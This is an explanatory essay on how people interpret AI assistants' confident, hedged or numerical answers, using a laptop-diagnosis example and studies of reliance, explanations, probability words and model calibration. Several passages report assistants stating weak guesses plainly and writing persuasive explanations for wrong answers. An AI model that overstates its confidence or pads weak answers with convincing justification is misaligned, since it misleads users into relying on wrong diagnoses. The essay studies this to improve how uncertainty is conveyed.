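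A flat statement can be a sensible way to offer a guess. Quillien, Bramley and Lucas argue that someone who says "Germany will win the World Cup" is often summarizing a more complicated opinion, and doesn't have to think Germany will probably win. But as with guesses about where Latif will study, this works only if listeners know the speaker is guessing.

### Reliance on plain statements

Zhou and colleagues also tested how people respond to the wording alone. They asked 25 people to imagine playing a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin. Each person saw 106 questions about the capitals of little-known countries, with only the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's". They then chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later.

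| Type of opening | Example | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | "I'm certain it's" | Nearly 90% |
| Plain | "The answer is" | Nearly 90% |
| Doubtful | "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | About 10% |

The participants never saw an answer, which isolates the effect of the wording but makes the comparison artificial, since a real reader can ask whether the answer is plausible. Their choices show that leaving out the hedge has almost the same effect as adding "I'm certain". But they had only two options, so the choices can't show whether a reader gives a plain answer a 60% or a 99% chance of being right.

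People can learn how far to trust a speaker's wording if they find out which answers were right. In a longer version of the game, new groups of 25 played 50 rounds with feedback. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up earned nothing. When Marvin sounded certain only if he was right and doubtful only if he was wrong, people relied on the certain answers 94% of the time in the early rounds and 99% after about 20 rounds. Another group received five confident wrong answers among the first 20. Their scores fell and stayed lower in the later rounds, after Marvin's wording had become dependable again.

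Laptop owners get little feedback of this kind. Someone who replaces the battery and still has a faulty laptop learns that one diagnosis was wrong, but can't tell from that how often the assistant's plain statements are right.

### The gap between the model's confidence and the reader's

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked readers for the percentage chance that a model's answer was correct, then compared it with the model's own confidence. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered short-answer trivia questions. The model's confidence was the token probability of the letter it chose for exam questions, and P(True), the probability it assigned to its own answer being true, for trivia.

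The choice of questions makes this study a good test of how people read weak guesses. Steyvers and colleagues picked 350 exam questions for each model and 336 trivia questions so that the model's confidence ranged fairly evenly from low to high. On about half of the trivia questions, the model's confidence in its answer was below 50%. Accuracy on the selected questions was 55% for GPT-3.5, 50% for PaLM 2 and 63% for GPT-4o.

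In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with the model's answer and its usual explanation, then stated the probability that the answer was right. They overestimated the accuracy of all three models. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' confidence |
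|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were weak, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better calibrated. For GPT-3.5's answers, their calibration error was about 29 percentage points, the same as everyone else's.

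Some of the overestimation may come from how the questions were selected. People who are used to asking easier questions would expect too much of a model that is right only half the time on this set. But that can't explain the low AUROC, which depends on the order of the ratings, not how high they are.

#### Longer explanations

Another 179 people read answers in nine versions. The model wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and added a long explanation, a short one or none. The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, the short ones 24 to 34, and the versions without an explanation about nine words.

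Readers' confidence followed the stated level of certainty, but it also rose with the length of the explanation and was lowest when there was none. Longer explanations didn't help readers spot mistakes. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 without any, too small a difference to favor either. An owner might similarly find "It's the battery" more convincing after a paragraph about how batteries lose capacity with age, although the paragraph would be equally true of the 65 laptops with some other fault.

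Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why models write such convincing explanations for weak answers. Developers train models on human preferences, and people prefer longer, more detailed explanations. A model that has already written an answer may also produce whatever text best supports it.

The researchers estimated the effect of honest wording by keeping only the ratings where the stated certainty happened to match the model's actual confidence. Readers' calibration and AUROC were both better in this subset. This is a simulation, since nobody in the experiment used an assistant that worded all its answers this way.

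Better judgment didn't help people answer more accurately. People who read exam questions also answered them, choosing the model's option 82% of the time. When they chose a different option, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's option would have been right 39% of the time. They could sometimes tell that an answer was weak but didn't know enough to replace it. A laptop owner is better off because checking for heat takes five minutes and requires no expertise.

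### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effect of an explanation from that of links to sources. They gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers and a reply from a fictional assistant called Theta. Theta was right half the time, which the participants didn't know. Some replies contained only the answer, and others added a one-paragraph explanation, three links or both.

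| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Wanted to ask a follow-up question (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 71% / 65% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 28% / 28% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 34% / 47% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 13% / 26% |

People were more likely to agree with wrong bare answers than with right ones because Theta's mistakes often matched what they already suspected. Kim and colleagues had used only questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Differences between the rows are more informative. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

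Participants rated the bare answers below 3 out of 7 for justification, and about two thirds wanted to ask something more, but they still adopted the answer almost three quarters of the time. An owner told only "It's the battery" may therefore be dissatisfied enough to ask why, and the explanation may then end the questions without making the diagnosis any more likely to be right. The experiment can't show what asking would have achieved, because nobody received a reply to a follow-up question.

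Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People who click may already be more careful than those who don't, so we can't attribute all of this difference to the links.

People were also more careful when an explanation contradicted itself, as three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by accident in only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

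An explanation can make people worse at finding errors, even when that is their only task. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles. Seventy percent of the facts were correct. People given the full article accepted 71.5% of the facts, and people given the three most relevant passages accepted 64.7%. Those given an explanation written by a language model accepted 86.5% and caught fewer errors.

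Total accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, because someone who accepts nearly everything also accepts more of the correct facts. The researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer it was given, although its explanation sometimes disputed a wrong one. An assistant explaining its best guess is usually in the same position. If the guess is a worn battery, its task is to describe the signs of a worn battery, not those of overheating.

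### Reasoning onward from the best guess

People can also state their doubt correctly and then ignore it at the next step. In *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference*, Gettys, Kelly and Peterson (1973) studied problems in which one uncertain conclusion feeds into another, and found that people tended to carry forward only the most likely conclusion, as if it were true. Murphy and Ross (1994) found the same tendency when people made predictions about things that could belong to any of several categories.

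One way to detect whether people consider only the most likely possibility is to change the less likely one and see whether their predictions change. In one story, a man walking up to a house is probably a real estate agent, but some readers are told he could be a cable repair worker and others that he could be a burglar. A burglar would be more interested in how sturdy the doors are, so readers who consider both possibilities should think the man is more likely to look at the doors when he might be a burglar. The change mostly made no difference. Ross and Murphy, in *Category-based predictions*, report that people used only one category even when the story emphasized the uncertainty.

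In *Uncertainty in Category-Based Induction*, Murphy and Ross acknowledge that the early evidence relied on finding no effect, which could also mean that the experiment had missed one. They introduced problems in which a single answer shows how the person reasoned.

*Reasoning with uncertain categories* (Murphy, Chen and Ross) gives an example with children's drawings. Federico has drawn seven squares, four striped and three black, and Cyrus has drawn four squares. Someone finds a new square, and the participant says who probably drew it, how likely that is, and what pattern it will have. Federico is the best guess, and more of his squares are striped than black. But black is more common across both children's squares, so it is the better prediction.

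People understood that Federico might not be the artist, and in problems like this they gave the likelier child about a 70% chance on average. Yet they made the prediction that took both children into account only 34% of the time. This rose to 69% when they first had to write down a probability for every child. Telling people the probabilities, such as 67% for one child and 33% for the other, didn't help. In that experiment, 32% took both children into account when they were told the probabilities and 47% when they weren't, a difference that could be due to chance.

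Even the 34% is too high, because some people reach the right prediction by miscounting. After correcting for such errors, Murphy and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of answers come from actually combining the possibilities.

In an experiment with two equally likely children, over half of the predictions fitted only the child the participant had named, although most participants put that child's chance at exactly 50%. Some researchers suspect that people ignore who drew what and just look at similar pictures, but this result makes that hard to believe as a general explanation.

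#### The owner who buys a battery

Suppose the laptop owner buys a new battery and has an online exam the next day. The owner wants to know whether the laptop will get through it. For illustration, these are the chances for each possible cause once the new battery is in:

| Cause | Chance of this cause | Chance of getting through the exam | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn battery | 35% | 95% | 33.25% |
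| Overheating | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| Faulty memory | 15% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Power circuit | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Something else | 15% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 57.25% |

The correct prediction is the total, about a 57% chance of success. An owner who considers only the best guess uses just the first row and expects 95%.

The mistake leads the owner to the wrong decision. If borrowing a laptop costs $30 and a shutdown during the exam would cost the equivalent of $200, the owner who believes 95% expects to lose $10 by not borrowing (5% of $200), and so doesn't borrow. The actual expected loss is about $86 (42.75% of $200), almost three times the cost of borrowing.

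The laptop example also reproduces the burglar test. If overheating laptops had an 80% chance of lasting through the exam instead of 20%, the total would rise from 57% to 72%, but an owner who looks only at the first row would still say 95%.

#### When people do consider the alternatives

People do better in some kinds of decisions. In *Decision making under uncertain categorization* (2014), participants advised a professor who wanted to bring a useful book to a student but had forgotten the student's major. There was a 65% chance that the student was in science and a 35% chance that the student was in business. One book was useful to 65% of science majors and 3% of business majors, and another was useful to 41% of science majors and 78% of business majors. The second book was less likely to be useful to a science major, but its overall chance of being useful was higher, at 54% compared with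 43%.

In the first experiment, which used several stories like this, people chose the better option 56% of the time. In later experiments that added a third option, they chose it 70% of the time. That is well above the rate for the drawings, perhaps because people had to take an action or because a table showed them all the percentages.

But many people were probably averaging the percentages without thinking about which ones mattered. When the likelier category had a 90% to 95% chance, the compromise was no longer the best choice, yet 34% still chose it in the later experiments. The tendency to reason from a single possibility is therefore strong but not universal, and people who avoid it can give an unlikely possibility too much weight.

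An outcome can also feel likelier than it is when it is more likely than each of the alternatives. In a 1998 raffle experiment by Windschitl and Wells, people imagined holding 21 of 88 tickets, a 24% chance of winning. They felt more certain of winning when the other five players held between 12 and 15 tickets each than when one of them held 52, although their chance was the same. The battery is likewise clearly the most likely cause, at 35% against 25% for overheating, so an owner may feel surer of it than if the only alternative had a 65% chance.

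### Weather and election forecasts

Forecasters give best guesses to millions of people, and their experience shows how readers handle a prominent central value. Maps from the US National Hurricane Center show a cone around a storm's expected path. The agency has traditionally sized the cone so that the middle of the storm stays inside it about two thirds of the time. Many maps also show the single most likely path as a line down the middle of the cone.

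In August 2004, the center line of Hurricane Charley's forecast cone pointed to the Tampa area. The storm turned and struck the coast well to the south, still inside the cone. Broad and colleagues (2007) studied the public's response to that season's forecasts and concluded that many people had focused on the line and given too little attention to the area around it.

An experiment by Wu and colleagues (2014) casts doubt on the idea that the line itself is to blame. They showed 162 students maps of imaginary hurricanes and asked how likely each storm was to strike eight parts of the Gulf of Mexico region. The students gave the highest chance to the area in the storm's path but didn't give the other areas a chance of zero. Their judgments were much the same whether the map showed a line, a cone or both. However, the students had to think about all eight areas to answer the question, just as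 Murphy and colleagues' participants had to think about every child when they wrote down a chance for each. Residents deciding whether to leave home aren't asked to estimate the chance for every area.

People can mistake a statement of uncertainty for a definite forecast. Savelli and Joslyn (2013) gave people temperature forecasts with a range that had an 80% chance of containing the actual value. When the range appeared as a bracket, roughly a third of the participants read its top as the daytime high and its bottom as the nighttime low, though the range described a single temperature. The mistake was much rarer when the range appeared only as text.

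Experience can correct the impression that a single figure is exact. In a US survey by Morss and colleagues (2008), nearly everyone who read a forecast high of 75°F expected the actual high to fall somewhere around it. People can compare forecasts with the weather every day, but few laptop owners have seen enough diagnoses to know how often those are wrong.

Election forecasts raise a related problem even though the favorite's chance is usually above 50%. A projected vote share of 52% with a standard error of 2 points gives a candidate about an 84% chance of winning a two-way race. Both numbers describe the same forecast, but the 84% sounds more decisive. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed people forecasts of a hypothetical race and found that those who saw a chance of winning were more certain of the result than those who saw a vote share. Some also confused the two numbers.

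In a second experiment, participants played a game in which voting cost them money. They voted less often when a stated chance of winning made the result look settled. It is harder to tell whether forecasts have this effect in real elections, because people also vote out of duty, habit or loyalty, which the game left out. The finding about certainty doesn't depend on the game, and the 2016 US presidential election is a case where it would matter. The website FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump about a 29% chance on the eve of his victory, yet many people took the result as proof that the forecast had been wrong.

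### What people do in real conversations

In experiments, researchers can measure belief by asking people about it. Recordings of ordinary use are more realistic but harder to interpret. A small study by Kim and colleagues falls between the two. They watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each, with as many follow-up questions to ChatGPT as they liked. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 of the 48 tasks, and in nine of those the participant ended up agreeing with it. Participants' average confidence in those nine answers was 6.15 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly higher than when they agreed with a right answer (5.97).

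Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied the same question on a much larger scale. They collected 489,283 pairs of an assistant's reply and the user's next message from about 98,000 conversations, most of them with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or Perplexity, up to October 2025. A language model sorted the messages. In 368,644 pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users questioned it in 28.7% of these pairs, by asking for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?") or by disputing it, and carried on without visibly questioning it in the other 71.3%.

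This differed little when replies expressed uncertainty. After accounting for the topic, the length of the reply, the model and other factors, Biswas and Lin found that the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher when a reply expressed uncertainty, and the ratio of disputing to accepting was 4% higher. In conversations about technical problems, which would include the laptop, the first ratio was 8% higher and the second was 14% lower. These associations don't show that expressing uncertainty caused the differences, because an assistant may hedge more on difficult questions, whose answers users might doubt anyway.

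That relationship is far weaker than the one in Zhou and colleagues' game, where an opening that expressed doubt cut reliance from nearly 90% to about 10%. One reason may be that the game offered "look it up" as one of two buttons, while a user in a real conversation has to think of checking. Users who doubt a reply may also check it outside the conversation, which the transcript wouldn't show.

The replies also gave users little to check. About 32% referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The first figure is probably too high, since a manual check suggested that about a third of the detected references weren't real ones. The records had also lost some of the sources that users originally saw.

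How often users questioned replies also varied widely. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users in the most skeptical tenth questioned more than 70% of the replies. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14%) than when they wanted help with writing (5%).

None of this measures what users believed. Someone who replies "Which battery should I buy?" counts as accepting the diagnosis, whether they think it is 95% or 40% likely to be right. If the battery is cheap enough, buying it makes sense even for an owner who knows it probably won't solve the problem. A user who asks "Are you sure?" may doubt the diagnosis, or may trust the assistant enough to let it check itself. Biswas and Lin also had to exclude every assistant reply that the user did not answer, so the data omit an owner who reads "It's the battery", closes the conversation and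 orders a new battery.

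## Choosing words and numbers for a guess below 50%

"Likely" and "probably" are poor choices for a 35% guess such as "It's the battery." People readily use both words for the leading possibility even when its chance is low, but they also take them to mean a chance well above 50%. Giving a number avoids most of this confusion, though it doesn't show that the battery is the most likely cause.

### "Likely" and "most likely"

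In *What is a "likely" amount?*, Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022) ran six studies with 2,228 people to find out which outcomes people call likely. The closest to the laptop example was about a political science exam. Each student would get a question drawn from a bank of 100 questions about eight countries, and a bar chart showed how many there were about each country. Participants chose "likely" or "not likely" for three outcomes:

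| Question about | Chance | Share who called it "likely" |
|---|---|---|
| The UK | 25% | 89% |
| Russia | 20% | 79% |
| Canada, France, Germany or Italy | 25% | 40% |

The question had a 25% chance of being about the UK, but nearly nine in ten participants called that topic likely. Far fewer used the word for a group of four countries that together had the same 25% chance. Misreading the chart doesn't explain this, because participants who correctly answered three questions about it chose "likely" about as often as the rest.

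In another study, participants saw a bar chart of the possible costs of a road project. The tallest bar, for £100 million to £110 million, stood for a 15% chance. Among participants who chose between the two labels, 88% called costs in that range likely. Others gave a number instead, and on average they put the chance at 55%. Costs above £130 million had a slightly higher chance, 18%, but only 28% called them likely, and the average estimate was 37%.

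"Most likely" was hardly any safer. In three further studies, participants filled in the range of costs that experts would call "likely" or "most likely", then the chance that the experts would give that range. A "likely" range ought to be wide enough to cover more than half of the possibilities, while a "most likely" range could be just the tallest bar. These are the average answers:

| What participants saw | Width of range: "likely" / "most likely" | Chance given: "likely" / "most likely" |
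|---|---|---|
| Smooth curve | £45m / £45m | 62% / 66% |
| Bar chart | £45m / £38m | 69% / 71% |
| Bar chart with percentages | £36m / £36m | 54% / 48% |
| Same chart, both phrases | £35m / £24m | 57% / 53% |

Only people who judged "likely" and "most likely" side by side gave clearly different ranges, and 20% of them made the "most likely" range the wider one. Printing percentages above the bars didn't stop many participants from overestimating the chance. Of the 43 who took "likely" to mean only the tallest bar, which was marked 16%, ten put its chance at 15% or 16% and most put it above 50%. With "most likely", about half of those who chose that bar still put its chance above 50%.

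### Why people call a 25% outcome likely

Teigen and colleagues argue that people call an outcome "likely" when it is representative of the whole set. Middling costs, unlike extreme ones, are typical of a road project, whatever their exact chances. But when people have to give a number, they use the usual meaning of "likely", around 70%, possibly because a question about a single outcome makes them think only about whether it will happen.

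This account explains the answers about costs better than those about countries. Costs have a middle, but the chart listed the countries alphabetically, so the UK had no central position. Yet participants were more willing to call the UK outcome likely (89%) than an exam score with the same 25% chance (65%). Teigen and colleagues hadn't predicted this and find it hard to explain. They suggest that the word "drawn" made people think of a lottery, where any result can seem likely because nothing rules it out.

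People may also call an outcome likely because it is more probable than the alternatives, as in the raffle experiment by Windschitl and Wells. That would explain the result for the UK and, more loosely, for Russia, which came second. It would also mean that someone could call both the battery and overheating likely.

The choice of labels also limits these findings. Participants who thought neither "likely" nor "not likely" suited a 25% front-runner still had to pick one, and "not likely" may have sounded too dismissive. Teigen and colleagues propose also offering words such as "possible" and "uncertain". They compared "likely" with "most likely" only for costs, so their studies don't show how people read "the most likely cause" when there are several separate causes.

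### Official scales

Several organizations have tried to standardize what probability words mean by assigning each word a range of probabilities. US intelligence agencies use the scale in a directive called ICD 203. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) presents three others, from NATO, the European Food Safety Authority and the United Nations climate panel (IPCC).

| Scale | Meaning of "likely" | Term for a 35% chance |
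|---|---|---|
| US intelligence | 55–80% | Unlikely |
| NATO | 60–90% | Unlikely |
| European Food Safety Authority | 66–90% | About as likely as not |
| IPCC | 66–100% | About as likely as not |

On all four scales, "likely" applies only to chances above one half, so it doesn't fit the battery. The scales differ on what to call a 35% chance. "Unlikely" could discourage the owner from checking the battery at all, while "about as likely as not" suggests a chance of about 50%.

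As Teigen and colleagues point out, these scales only make sense for yes-or-no questions. NATO defines "even chance" as 40% to 60%, but if ten equally good runners have an even chance of winning a race, each has a 10% chance. Similarly, the possible causes of the laptop's fault have chances between 10% and 35%, so NATO's scale would label every one "unlikely", even though one of them must be right. Each label would be accurate, but the owner still wouldn't know which cause to check first.

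A word can also change meaning within one forecast. "Rain is likely" suggests a chance of about 70%, but "5 mm of rain is likely" may only mean that 5 mm is the forecaster's best guess. Even the IPCC has used "likely" for an amount, when it stated that the sea was 4 to 6 meters higher about 125,000 years ago.

### Putting numbers beside the words

An official scale helps only if readers look at it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people statements from US intelligence reports that contained "likely", "unlikely", "very likely" or "very unlikely". Participants gave the range of chances they thought the writers meant. One group saw only the words. The others were offered the official meanings in one of three ways: a table they could open, a range that appeared when they hovered over the word, or a range in brackets after the word.

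With words alone, the participants' ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32% on average. Adding the numbers in brackets raised the overlap to 66%. The table and the hover text raised it to only 39% and 40%, partly because fewer than half of the participants used them. If an assistant explained its terms on a separate help page, many readers would probably not use that either.

Readers may not need a probability word once they have the number. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, gave 1,202 people a forecast about whether half of a group of endangered civilians would survive. It contained a word from the NATO scale, the matching range of numbers, or both. Participants had seen the scale beforehand, but only 40% of those who read the word alone gave a best estimate within the official range. The figure was 69% both for those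 who read the numbers alone and for those who read the word and the numbers.

Many people who saw only a word seemed unable to turn it into a probability. About 37% of them answered between 49% and 51%, compared with 9% of those who saw both a word and a number and 6% of those who saw only numbers. The median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%.

A word may even distort how people interpret the number next to it. Mandel and Irwin describe an experiment by Knapp and colleagues in which some people read about the risks of a cancer treatment in words and numbers, such as "common" with "up to 1 in 10", and others read only the numbers. Both groups overestimated the risks, but the group that saw the words did so by much more. "The battery is likely (35%)" could mislead readers in a similar way, because the word suggests a chance twice as high as the number. This is an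 inference, since these experiments paired words with numbers meant to match and asked about one event at a time.

### Which way a phrase points

Two phrases can express the same chance and still encourage opposite decisions. "There's a chance it's the battery" draws attention to the possibility that the battery is at fault, and "It's doubtful that it's the battery" to the possibility that it isn't. Psychologists call this property directionality and test for it by having people complete sentences that end in "because". People mention the player's skill when completing "She has a chance of winning, because", but her opponent's when completing "It's uncertain that she'll win, because".

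Teigen describes a 1999 experiment he ran with Brun about a woman considering a new migraine treatment. Nearly everyone who read that there was "some possibility" it would help advised her to try it, compared with only a third of those who read that this was "quite uncertain." Yet people took both phrases to mean a chance of about 30% to 35%, practically the same as the battery's. Among participants who saw only a number, 58% recommended the treatment.

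A phrase's direction can also affect which forecaster seems to have been right. Teigen (2025), in *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, recalls an experiment with two forecasters. One said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20, and the other said it was "not quite certain". Two thirds of participants thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. But when another group imagined that the price had reached $20, two thirds judged the first forecaster more right. Owners who rate a diagnosis after the repair might make the same mistake.

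Low percentages don't clearly suggest whether to expect an outcome. According to Teigen's review, people who had to explain a 30% chance gave reasons for the outcome about half the time. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) tested forecasts that a stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially or had "about a 25% chance" of doing so. They concluded that words convey what to do more clearly than numbers, but convey the probability less clearly. "Unlikely" was especially poor at conveying the probability, since participants translated it as 48% on average.

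Collins and Mandel therefore recommend that experts separate forecasts from advice, with numbers for the forecast and reasons for the advice. This suits the laptop example, because a 35% chance makes the battery worth testing but doesn't yet justify buying an $80 replacement. The owner might buy one after hearing "There's a good chance it's the battery," or skip the test after hearing "It's unlikely to be the battery." In his lecture, Teigen mentions newer work by Juanchich and colleagues, which found that people tend to disregard events described as unlikely. Stating the chance and then adding "test it before you buy a new one" addresses both decisions without relying on a single phrase.

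### "35%" or "about one in three"

One objection to numbers is that they look like measurements. Wintle and colleagues describe how Barnes introduced numbers in a Canadian intelligence unit between 2004 and 2011. Analysts added a figure from 0/10 to 10/10 after words such as "very unlikely". The analysts resisted at first, especially the idea of percentages, because readers might think someone had calculated the figures scientifically. Barnes reported that they got used to the numbers and paid more attention to their judgments as a result.

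The analysts' concern applies to the laptop too. An estimate of 35% from 20 sampled replies has an interval of 18% to 57%, which covers only sampling error. "34.7%" would be far too precise, and even "35%" might suggest that the assistant had looked at repair records. Teigen cites a principle from Budescu and Wallsten that a statement should be only as precise as the knowledge behind it. He also notes that readers take round numbers and words such as "about" as signs that a figure is approximate.

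"About one in three" follows this advice and is almost as accurate as 35%. The Brier penalty for rounding 35% to one in three is (0.35 − 0.333)², or about 0.0003. If a reader takes "likely" to mean 70%, the penalty is 0.35², or 0.1225, more than 400 times as large. That reader's expected score is the same as if they had ruled the battery out, because 70% and 0% are equally far from 35%.

A frequency can also make clear what the number refers to, as in "Of 100 laptops with this problem, about 35 have a worn battery." That wording is honest only if the assistant has some basis for such a count. "About one in three" makes a weaker claim and sounds more natural in conversation. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI preferred conversational wording to percentages. None of the experiments described here compared "about one in three" with "35%", so they don't show whether people understand the fraction better.

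A range such as "25% to 45%" is another option, and Mandel and Irwin's participants understood such ranges much better than words. But a range gives the owner two uncertainties to think about, one about the fault and one about the estimate. For someone deciding whether to test a battery, "about one in three" is probably enough.

### Whether models' hedges track their confidence

An assistant that chooses its own hedges needs to know what they mean and use them consistently. Current models are better at knowing what they mean. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, had 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, translate 11 expressions into numbers. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but their numbers were mostly somewhat higher. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and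 people at about 37%.

Models are much less consistent when they use hedges in their own answers. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) instructed 13 models to hedge when uncertain and gave them 11 sets of questions. They measured a model's confidence in each sentence by sampling more replies and counting how many didn't contradict it, then averaged the confidence for each hedge. If a model used hedges consistently, a "probably" that averaged 70% confidence on half of one set, for example, would also average 70% on the other half and on other sets.

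Within one set of questions, the average confidence for a hedge predicted GPT-5's confidence with an error of 11 percentage points. When Liu and Cohan applied the average to a different set, the error rose to 26 points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the errors were only 8 and 12 points, but the model used its different hedges at nearly the same level of confidence, so a reader could have learned little from whether it wrote "probably" or "possibly".

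Most models seemed to rank their hedges consistently across sets of questions, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings was 0.88 when the comparison included sentences without a hedge, and 0.27 when it didn't. A hedge from such a model may indicate some doubt, but the choice of hedge shows little about how much.

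These results concern agreement between a model's own replies, which can be high even when the replies are wrong. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared hedges with accuracy instead. They collected people's ratings of thousands of hedged sentences and trained a small model to predict how much confidence a sentence conveys. They applied it to models' answers, including GPT-5 mini's answers to SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. GPT-5 mini gets about 20% of these right, so most of its answers are weak guesses.

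When GPT-5 mini answered in its usual way, the confidence its wording conveyed had a calibration error of 48 percentage points. Telling it to hedge when uncertain reduced the error to 34 points, and asking for a numerical confidence reduced it to 29. On an easier set of questions, hedges had a lower error than numbers (21 points versus 32), although the numbers were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Tao and colleagues also improved a smaller model's hedges by fine-tuning it.

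Another remedy is to work out what each hedge means when a particular model uses it. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) first interpreted models' hedges using the average probabilities that people had assigned to 115 such phrases in earlier research. These values helped separate right answers from wrong ones in seven of eight tests, but did worse than chance for GPT-4o on grade-school math. Duan and colleagues then calculated new values from how often answers with each hedge were right. If 35% of a model's "probably" answers were right, for example, "probably" would get a value near 35%.

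This helps software that reads the hedges, but not an owner who takes "probably" to mean 70%. The values may also not work for new kinds of questions, since Liu and Cohan's results changed so much from one set to another. A developer might do better to first estimate the probability with one of the methods described earlier, then have the assistant put that number into words.

### Five versions of the laptop reply

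Suppose the assistant has a sound estimate of 35% for the battery. It could word the reply in these ways:

| Reply | Shows that the battery leads | Shows that the battery is probably fine | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's probably the battery." | Yes | No | Tests of "likely" and "probable" |
| "It's most likely the battery." | Yes | No | Tests with ranges of costs |
| "It's possibly the battery." | No | Unclear | Tests of "possible" |
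| "There's about a 35% chance it's the battery." | No | Yes | Tests of numbers for single events |
| "The battery is my top guess, at about one in three, so it is more likely something else." | Yes | Yes | Inference from tests of similar parts |

People usually take "probably" to mean a chance of around 70%, so it is the wrong word for any guess below 50%. If the assistant added a number, the number would conflict with the word. A developer who reads the first reply may not notice the problem, because "probably" sounds natural for the most likely answer.

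"It's most likely the battery" can mean that the battery is more likely than any other cause, or that it is very probably at fault. In the human ratings that Duan and colleagues collected, "most likely" averaged 85%, the same as "very likely", though it had only 27 ratings. "The battery is the most likely cause" is more clearly a comparison, and it is true. But the road-cost studies give little reason to expect readers to infer a chance below 50% from it, so it needs a number too.

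"Possibly" is a poor word for a 35% chance because readers interpret it so differently. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models express doubt in words, people use "possible" for chances from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. That average isn't far from 35%, but some people take the word to mean almost no chance, while others take it to mean about 50%. If a quarter of readers took it as 5% and the rest as 50%, the average would be 39%, yet every reader would be at least 15 points away from the true figure. "Possibly" also doesn't show which explanation is most likely, since it would describe overheating or faulty memory equally well.

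"There's about a 35% chance it's the battery" conveys the probability best of the first four, but the owner can't tell from it whether the battery is the most likely cause. A single other cause might account for the remaining 65%, in which case the owner should check that first. Adding "more than any other single cause" would fix this.

The last reply gives the battery's rank, its chance and the chance that it isn't at fault. There is some indirect support for stating both sides. In Teigen's review, people gave reasons for and against an outcome only after phrases such as "a fifty-fifty chance", which explicitly allow for both. The end of the reply is ambiguous, however. "It is more likely something else" could mean that one particular rival has a higher chance than the battery, which would contradict "top guess". A clearer version would be:

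> The battery is the most likely single cause, at about one in three. There's about a two-in-three chance that it's fine, so I'd test it before buying a new one.

This wording follows from the evidence, but the experiments described here didn't test it as a whole. A developer could test it against the other versions by showing each to different owners, then asking which cause is most likely, how likely it is and what they would do next. If the wording works, most owners should name the battery, put its chance near 35% and decide to test it. They still won't know what to check if the battery passes, because the reply mentions no other cause.

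## Presenting the alternatives

A list of other causes gives the owner something to check if the battery turns out to be fine. Like doctors, the assistant has to decide how many alternatives to list, what order to put them in, whether to give their probabilities, and how to say that the cause may not be on the list.

### How doctors list possible causes

A differential diagnosis is a doctor's list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. For a young adult with chest pain, it might begin with a strained muscle and acid reflux, but also include a blood clot in the lung. The clot is far less likely than the strain, but it can kill, so the doctor considers it from the start.

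Richardson, Wilson and colleagues advised doctors in a 1999 guide to weigh how likely each condition is, how serious it would be to miss, and how well it responds to treatment. This gives doctors a leading diagnosis, a few alternatives worth testing for, and other conditions too unlikely to test for yet.

In the laptop example, a swollen battery corresponds to the clot. Suppose 1 in 100 of these laptops has one, and ignoring it leads to an average of $5,000 in fire damage. A quick look at the case is then worth up to $50, even though a cause with a 1% probability wouldn't make a short list ordered by probability alone.

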